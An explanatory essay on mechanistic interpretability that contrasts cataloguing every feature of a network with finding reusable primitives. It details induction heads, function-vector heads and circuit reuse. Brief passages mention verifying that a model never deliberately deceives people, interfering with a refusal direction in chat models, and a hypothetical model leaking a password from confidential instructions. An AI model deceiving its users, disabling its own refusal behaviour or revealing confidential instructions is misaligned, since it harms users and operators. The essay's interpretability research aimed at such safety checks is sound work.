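# Does understanding a neural network require listing all its parts or finding its reusable algorithms?

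## What are the two views of understanding a model?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Developers choose the training data and the network's general layout, but they don't write the steps by which the finished network recognises a dog or answers a question, and they usually don't know those steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

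Researchers disagree about what this knowledge would consist of. On the catalogue view, understanding a model requires identifying all or nearly all of its parts. On the primitives view, it requires finding a small set of computations that the model reuses, called primitives, and working out how the model combines them. A primitive can be as simple as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Few people hold either view in its pure form. Chris Olah, who worked on vision models at OpenAI and later on language models at Anthropic, has made some of the best-known statements of both.

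### The parts of a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96). A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. The activation of one neuron rises when a curve at a certain angle appears in its part of the picture.

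A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the earlier layers' outputs. If a prompt mentions Dallas, one layer can add a vector that stands for Texas, and a later layer can use it.

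Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "Maria lost her keys", a head can bring information about Maria to the position of "her". A head's output at position i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ determine which positions the information comes from, and the fixed matrix W determines what the head copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separate, which makes a head much easier to study than it looks.

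A feature is a property that the model represents, such as the presence of a curve or the fact that a text is in German. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly it is present. In a classic example from word vectors, "king" − "man" + "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

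Many neurons stand for more than one feature, which makes a network harder to understand. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If two connected neurons each stand for five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

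The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), three colours in a two-dimensional space, is about the smallest case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed superposition in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

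This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like its neighbour at roughly a third of full strength. A network can filter out such faint signals as long as few features are active at once. Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room than a plane. Only n directions can be at exact right angles to each other in n dimensions, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n.

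A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining detectors for windows in the upper part of its receptive field with detectors for wheels in the lower part. A description like this is a causal hypothesis, which researchers usually test by ablation or patching. Ablation removes an activation. If the description of the car circuit is right, ablating the wheel detectors should weaken the car detector's response. Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered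 Sacramento.

Superposition makes it harder to draw a model's circuits. The method in *Circuit Tracing* trains a more interpretable component to approximate parts of the model, substitutes it for those parts, and then follows the computation through the replacement one prompt at a time.

### A list of every feature

The clearest source for the catalogue view is the section of *Toy Models of Superposition* headed "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing can show that a model does something, but it can't show that the model never will, because nobody can run every input. To support a claim of "never", researchers need a set they can check in full, and Elhage and colleagues proposed the set of all features. A method to "identify and enumerate over all features" would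 let researchers check such a claim against the whole network, and it might also reveal dangers that no one had thought to test for.

Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. In a network without it, each neuron is one feature, so the list is easy to make. In superposition, features are directions rather than neurons, and it isn't obvious how many to look for. Elhage and colleagues called any method that produces the full list a "solution to superposition". They argued that having the list is equivalent to being able to unfold the network's activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. One approach was to train models that don't use superposition, which would probably make them perform much worse. Another was to take an ordinary model and search for the directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders later did. These are small networks trained to rewrite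 activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The two approaches could also be combined.

Elhage and colleagues considered an easier alternative to listing every feature, which was to study only a narrow range of inputs. Features that tend to occur together are often at right angles to one another, so they may be neatly separated within that range. Elhage and colleagues rejected this as a basis for safety claims, because such claims have to hold on the full range of inputs and on inputs unlike anything in training.

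Another reason for wanting a complete list of features, unrelated to safety, is that it greatly simplifies the description of what a layer can do. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* sets out an ordering of sizes: the features active at one moment are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the features, and the features are far fewer than the patterns in which they can be active together. For example, if a layer represents 1,000 features and exactly ten are active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns, all built from those 1,000 features. Circuit analysis also depends on the list, because interpreting a weight between two components requires knowing what both represent.

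Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a feature, the kind of item such a list would contain. Counting any function of the input would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car", while counting only properties that people can understand would exclude anything a protein-folding model has learned that chemists don't yet know. They loosely define features as properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Any claim that a list of features is complete depends on this loose definition.

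Olah (2023) put the idea more tentatively in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the long-term aims of this research. He suggested that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", which could help researchers reason about everything the model could do. He called this vague and highly speculative, and tied it to claims of the form "this model will never lie". Neither text asserts that every kind of understanding needs a complete list, so the general form of the catalogue view is much stronger than the claims in its best-known sources.

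### A vocabulary of reusable steps

The primitives view has an older source, a brief passage in *Zoom In* on circuit motifs, a term from systems biology for patterns that recur across a complicated network. Olah and colleagues kept finding the same patterns in InceptionV1, including one they named "unioning over cases". For example, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them in neurons that respond to either. Understanding such a pattern once makes it easier to understand wherever it recurs. Olah and colleagues thought that studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits.

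Early work on language models was shaped by the same hope. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, and said they were looking for simple algorithmic patterns and motifs that would carry over to larger models. Choosing such small models makes sense only if large ones reuse some of what the small ones do.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, which proposes a research programme called AlgEval. They define primitives as the basic elements needed to implement a specific algorithm, and they expect most of them to be domain-general, meaning useful across many kinds of task. Their examples, drawn from earlier interpretability research, include detecting that an item has appeared before, retrieving something from memory, and suppressing a copy.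 They compare primitives to a vocabulary and the ways a model combines them to a grammar.

Eberle and colleagues borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps by which it solves it, and the physical machinery that carries out the steps. AlgEval focuses on the steps. A primitive that the weights implement in several ways could still be one entry in the library, whereas a catalogue of features and circuits would record each implementation separately.

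Under the programme, researchers would build a growing library of primitives, taken from the theory of algorithms or from observation, and devise simple tasks that need particular primitives. They would also keep a library of the mechanisms that implement each primitive. They would then study how primitives combine, and use ablation to check that each one works as described in its entry.

Eberle and colleagues tried part of this on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, Meta's openly available language model. The prompt described how a handful of rooms connect and asked whether a given path from the lobby to a goal room was valid. The pairs of rooms whose activations were most alike at each layer mostly did not trace out the order of a textbook search, as they should if each layer performed one step of it. The average proportion of steps that matched in sequence was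 0.18 for breadth-first search, which visits every room at one distance before going further, and 0.24 for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up. Attention was more informative. In the smaller model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and more to the wrong path in only three.

Eberle and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the model closes in on the goal without searching exhaustively. Assuming one step per layer, this is evidence against two well-defined hypotheses, and it's a fair example of how to test an algorithmic hypothesis. But it doesn't identify a primitive to add to the library. Activations for the goal room and its closest competitor moved steadily apart from layer to layer, and the researchers left the question of whether that separation is a primitive to future work.

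*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, comes closer to actual entries. It defines a primitive as a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process, such as picking the nearest neighbour in a route-planning problem. The team had Microsoft's Phi-4 write out its reasoning, sorted the activations at one layer into 50 clusters, and used another language model to label what the text was doing in each cluster. They then computed a vector v for a cluster from the outputs of selected attention heads and added it to the residual stream, changing the activation h to h + αv. If v captures a primitive, a positive α should make the operation more common in the model's output, and a negative α should make it less common. Injecting the vectors brought out the associated operations, which is causal evidence that particular primitives exist.

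This is much weaker evidence of how many primitives there are, because the researchers chose the number 50. The size of a primitive is also ambiguous. Picking the nearest city is one step in written reasoning, but the network may need many smaller operations to produce the words for it. Copying one token is a primitive on a quite different scale. Anyone who claims that a model runs on a small set of primitives needs to specify the scale.

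### Where the views overlap

The two views are less opposed than they sound. *Zoom In* says that researchers should build a solid foundation of well-understood circuits before studying motifs. Three years later, Olah explained why by comparing this to programming. Any program reduces to a processor's elementary instructions. Programmers don't think at that level, but they can examine those instructions when they need to check a claim. He wanted features and circuits to play the same role, with most of the interesting work done at higher levels.

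Olah also saw that the list might be too long for anyone to understand. He hoped that features come in families whose members differ in only one or two variables. Curve detectors at different angles are one family. In language models, his colleagues had found neurons that seemed to follow the template "token X in language Y". Even a vast database can be understood if it has a clear structure. So in Olah's view, the list comes first, and larger structure makes it understandable.

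Eberle and colleagues also want a catalogue, in their case of primitives, and they propose to test it with the same circuit methods. They differ from Olah over where to start. Olah distrusts starting with a hypothesis because, for almost any plausible one, a network contains a great deal of computation that correlates with it. For example, a researcher who expects a dog-head detector might train a simple classifier, known as a probe, on a layer's activations. The probe may succeed even if the layer has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, since together those predict a dog head very accurately. Eberle and colleagues answer that nobody looks at data without assumptions, so researchers do better to state their algorithmic hypotheses and test them against the network. The dog-head example shows why tests that rely on correlation can mislead. It is a weaker argument for listing everything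 first, because ablation and patching can expose a false hypothesis about one behaviour without a complete inventory of the rest of the network.

The remaining dispute is over whether listing features and finding primitives are each necessary or sufficient, and which should come first. Someone could think a full list of features necessary but not sufficient, because a list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues seem to have thought so, since they add in a footnote to their strategic section that one would want to know which circuits the worrying features take part in. Someone else could think a library of primitives necessary but doubt that it is sufficient, because a primitive for retrieving stored facts might explain how a model answers thousands of questions without showing which facts the model has stored. Either project is worth more if its results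 carry over from one model to the next, which depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features or circuits.

### Predicting, changing and ruling out

How much of a network someone needs to understand also depends on their goal. Sharkey and colleagues point out that some goals require understanding a single feature or circuit, while others require understanding the entire model.

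A person who knows that InceptionV1's car detector combines wheels below with windows above can predict from that one circuit that it will do badly on a photograph of an overturned car. Sharkey and colleagues require much more, because their definition includes successful prediction "even on arbitrary inputs", and any part of the network may matter on an arbitrary input. Many useful partial predictions fall between these extremes, and the two views might each do well on different ones.

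Changing a model's behaviour can take surprisingly little knowledge of the model. Sharkey and colleagues' review cites work by Arditi and others, who found a single direction in the activations of chat models that is causally important for refusing harmful requests. They could interfere with that direction without cataloguing the others. Precise changes are harder, because altering one piece of knowledge and leaving everything else alone requires knowing what else uses the same parts of the network. Later researchers found flaws in ROME, an early method for editing facts, and Sharkey and colleagues take these flaws as a sign that the field hasn't yet found the right components to edit.

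Ruling out a behavior requires accounting for the whole network, because "no mechanism in this network would cause it to do X" is a claim about everything in it. Sharkey and colleagues think that establishing the strong version, that nothing inside a model would make it deliberately misbehave, needs substantial progress both in dividing networks into parts and in describing what the parts do. For a narrower claim, they suggest that shallow descriptions could be enough if the division into parts is complete. For example, if researchers could identify every component, even rough labels might reveal that none has to do with bioweapons. This proposal, called enumerative safety, prioritizes covering every component over describing each one in depth. A library of primitives instead describes a few computations in detail and doesn't cover the rest of the network.

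## How does an induction head work, and how much does it explain?

The best-known candidate for a primitive is the induction head, an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers have traced this mechanism down to the weights in very small transformers, so it is about the best example the primitives view has. They still disagree about how much of a large model's behaviour it explains.

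### How two heads complete a name

The text "Marta Quint opened the letter. Nobody had warned Marta" has ten positions if each word is one token and the full stop is another. "Quint" is a reasonable guess for the next token, but a model whose training data didn't include this name can only get it from the text itself.

First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into the current position's residual stream. Position 2 then holds, in separate directions, the information that its own token is "Quint" and that the token before it was "Marta". Likewise, position 3 holds the information that its own token is "opened" and that the token before it was "Quint".

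The induction head sits in a later layer and uses these records at position 10. Like every attention head, it chooses where to attend by comparing vectors. It multiplies the residual stream xᵢ at the current position by a matrix Q to get a query, qᵢ = Q xᵢ. It multiplies the stream at each position so far by a matrix K to get a key, kⱼ = K xⱼ. Apart from a scaling constant, the attention weights are

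Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

These weights add up to 1, and the positions whose keys best match the query get the largest weights. In an induction head, Q picks out the current token, "Marta", while K picks out the record of the preceding token. The key at position 2 therefore represents "Marta", although the token there is "Quint". If the dot product is 6 at position 2 and 0 at the other nine positions, position 2 gets 403/412 of the attention, or about 98%.

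In the head's output, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, the matrix W keeps the information about the token at the attended position and removes the record of the token before it. So the head adds a vector for "Quint" to the stream at position 10. This raises the logit of "Quint", the score that the model converts into a probability.

The induction head's keys include the output of the previous-token head. If eⱼ is the original vector of the token at position j, and P is the matrix the previous-token head uses for copying, then after that head runs, xⱼ = eⱼ + P eⱼ₋₁, leaving out everything else in the stream. The dot product of query and key then contains the term (Q eᵢ) · (K P eⱼ₋₁), which compares the current token with the token before the candidate. Elhage and colleagues, who discovered induction heads, call this K-composition. A one-layer transformer can't do it, because its heads can compare the current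 token only with the candidate itself. It could copy "Quint" after "Marta" only if training had already made that pair plausible.

### The case from small models

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, which process each token position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads used its output. To test their account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy.

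Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If a head copies, its weights should map each token to a higher logit for that same token, and if it matches, they should pair each token with itself. The weight matrices for copying and matching both tend to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. All the induction heads scored near the top on both tests. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix can pass the eigenvalue test and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. Still, both the behaviour and the weights of induction heads support this explanation, and few explanations of neural networks have both kinds of evidence.

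The simple rule doesn't capture everything these heads do, even in a two-layer model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in a comment that accompanies *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). He replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match the last two tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained by the rule.

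### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might perform most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and it usually falls as a text goes on.

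Tracing weights was too hard in large models, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. A head qualifies if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. This definition doesn't specify a mechanism. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Marta" and copies its position to the current token, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Induction thus seems to be a primitive that weights can implement in more than one way.

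Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the loss gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

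The change also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the change, the model was worse at predicting this "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head should cause exactly this mistake, so the example is more persuasive than another correct completion would be.

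Timing alone doesn't establish the cause, since something else may have developed in the same window. For example, the model may have learned to combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. To get better evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

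where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This does the previous-token head's job, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than before.

A later theory helps explain when induction heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for how an induction head emerges. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

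The strongest evidence in Olsson and colleagues' paper comes from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The heads also contributed in small models with MLP layers, but the researchers considered the evidence for a majority contribution only suggestive.

The case was much weaker for large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them and had at most 15 snapshots of each one's training, compared with 200 for each small model. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational. They also gave a plausible alternative, which is that large models have room for many other combinations of heads that could form at the same time and together contribute more than induction heads do.

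The researchers did find induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy text literally. One attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another worked on short lines that followed a few patterns, each with its own label. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which shares the pattern of month and animal, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These examples make it plausible that a model can run the same operation on abstract representations as well as on tokens. But the researchers selected the examples, so there is little evidence here of how much such heads contribute overall.

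### Learning a task from examples

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model completes a new case. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the model should answer "late". The prompt contains no earlier "early" to match and no "late" to copy.

Function-vector heads are a better candidate for this kind of task. Todd and others, and independently Hendel and others, found that some attention heads produce a compact vector representing the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Adding that vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

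They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of attention that a head puts on the right token in a repeated random sequence. To get the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

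S = p(correct | shuffled prompt, with the average output) − p(correct | shuffled prompt).

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups shared no heads, and in the others they overlapped by only 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

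Because of this correlation, a researcher who removes the best induction heads may also remove some heads that the task depends on, and wrongly blame the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations of induction heads and function-vector heads, sparing any head that ranked in the top 2% of the other type. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

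The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. To limit this advantage, they scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others. This advantage also can't explain why removing induction heads did so little harm.

The results were different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with scale. So a large part of the dispute comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*. It reports that suppressing the formation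 of induction heads during training weakens in-context learning, and that encouraging their formation strengthens it. But this experiment used the loss measure, so it doesn't conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot results.

Other findings conflict with them more directly. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova in which ablating the strongest induction heads significantly worsened performance on language tasks and abstract pattern recognition. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that do both jobs.

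The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the task. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used few-shot prompts to make models recall items in order. Removing heads with high induction scores hurt recall more than removing random heads, as expected for a task that consists of finding what came next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger effect on artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

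How developers build a model also affects how much it relies on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with about 3 billion parameters. Another started shallow and grew to that depth by duplicating layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores damaged few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from early ones that the duplication had copied. Function-vector heads remained important too, so it seems unlikely that either kind of head accounts for the same share of in-context learning in every transformer.

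Induction may also help a model learn to use function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, and saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

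### Copying tokens and copying words

Models seem to use largely separate heads for literal copying and translation, even though the two look like the same operation at different levels of abstraction. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for heads that copy a whole word when it spans several tokens, for example when a model reads "waxwing" as "w", "ax" and "wing".

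Their prompts contained some random tokens followed by such a word, then the same random tokens again. They took one head's output just before the word would recur and patched it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after the next one, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. They tend to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models often store its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the earlier copy of the next token. Heads' scores for concept and token induction were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

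Ablating concept heads and token heads separately showed that they have different roles. The researchers gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, one of Meta's open models, removing concept heads hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing token heads ruined the model's copying of nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for that task. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

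Without its 32 strongest token induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. Both outputs largely preserved the meaning but changed the exact wording. A researcher who knew only the token mechanism would have expected copying to fail altogether.

Feucht and colleagues also separated concept heads from function-vector heads. They took the outputs of concept heads in Llama-2-7b from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the first prompt's word in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the word the same. So translation uses one set of heads for the word's meaning and another for the output language. The primitives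 view depends on results like this one, which identifies two operations and shows how they combine.

### What the mechanism leaves open

A comparison with Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models shows what induction adds. A one-layer model amounts to huge tables of which tokens make which others more likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for what a single head copies has about 2.5 billion entries. Researchers understand the algorithm and can look up any entry, but nobody can keep the whole table in mind. In a two-layer model, one sentence describing induction covers just as many pairs of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers can use it to predict successes on random sequences and mistakes on ordinary prose. A good explanation of how the model handles repeated text therefore doesn't require a list of everything it might repeat.

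But the sentence describes an ideal case, in which attention is sharp enough for exact copying. If the dot product at position 2 in the Marta example were 2 instead of 6, that position would get only about 45% of the attention and the other nine would share the rest. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can use this spread of attention to blend evidence from long matches, short matches and no match at all. Older language models, which counted how often one word followed another, used similar blending to handle rare sequences.

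Some words don't have a single successor to copy. "New" may precede "York" in one sentence and "Jersey" in the next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* proposes that induction heads with adaptive attention handle such cases. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) identifies a related kind of head, which Feucht and colleagues describe as encoding grammatical and semantic relations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps its core principle of retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences. That principle could be a single entry in a library of primitives, but it would be too general to predict which variant a model will use, or whether the model will copy a sentence exactly or paraphrase it.

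A head's score on random tokens also doesn't fully describe the head. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues examined, the strongest concept induction head was also the strongest function-vector head. An account of copying that covers only attention is incomplete too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations in eight small models. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. This doesn't make the MLP layer the more important part of the mechanism, because an MLP layer is much larger than a head.

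Knowing how a model copies something also isn't enough to predict what it will do with the copy. Olsson and colleagues found that their translation head often attended to the right foreign word without directly raising the logit of its translation, and they guessed that later layers do that. A customer-service model might use the same induction heads to repeat a customer's surname and to repeat a password from its confidential instructions. The mechanism explains how the password moved from one position to another. A researcher would have to study the rest of the circuit to find out why the model revealed it, or whether some later component normally prevents this.

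## Does a model use the same algorithms for different tasks?

Induction heads help with any text that repeats itself, but copying is unusually general. The primitives view also requires reuse across tasks that look different. A model might reuse components (the same heads or neurons matter for both tasks), a representation (a number is coded the same way in both), or an algorithm (the same steps run on different material). One kind of reuse doesn't guarantee another. A pocket calculator, for example, shows sums and square roots on the same display but may calculate them differently.

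### A circuit for names that also picks colours

Perhaps the best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to". The right answer is Anna, the indirect object, whose name has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Their tests supported the explanation but pointed to gaps in it.

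In outline, some heads (including induction heads) detect that "Tom" has occurred before. Inhibition heads then write a signal at the final position that makes later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Tom". Mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, so they mostly copy "Anna".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) pointed out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handles every task in its own way, having a circuit for each would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model. So they looked for the circuit for names in a different task, called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red scarf and a black key, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small is poor at this, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after checking that it had the circuit too.

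They traced both circuits with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while holding its other effects fixed. Together the two circuits contained 32 heads, 25 of which (78%) were in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The model detected repetition and copied the answer in much the same way in both tasks. The circuits differed mainly in the middle, where the colour task used three heads that carry information about the question to the final position, whereas the name task used three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

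GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This required knowing the right answer, so the improvement doesn't mean the model could have solved the task alone. The mover heads, which the researchers hadn't changed, also attended less to the wrong colours, and this is better evidence that inhibition works the same way in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues guess that the model can't do this by itself because information about the question reaches the final position too late for the inhibition heads to use.

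The overlap figure is weaker evidence than the repair, because some heads may matter for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

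### Ordinary addition for months and hours

A stricter test of a shared algorithm is to take an intermediate result from one task and see whether the model can use it in another. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than moving six steps around a circle of months, even though it represents the months in a circle, with December next to January.

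To establish this, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces of the residual stream, with at most 16 dimensions, that held a single quantity such as the starting month or the result. They could then patch that quantity alone:

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀),

where h₀ is the activation from the original prompt, h₁ is the activation from another prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They trained these subspaces separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. In all four tasks, the model combined its two inputs in the same place, the MLP in layer 18 at the last token.

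They then patched between tasks. A patch from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. A patch from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114, probably because questions about months never involve the hundreds digit. Counting either form as correct, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. Patches from two questions whose answer was March could produce different numbers, 3 and 15, so at this stage the model hadn't yet wrapped 15 around to 3.

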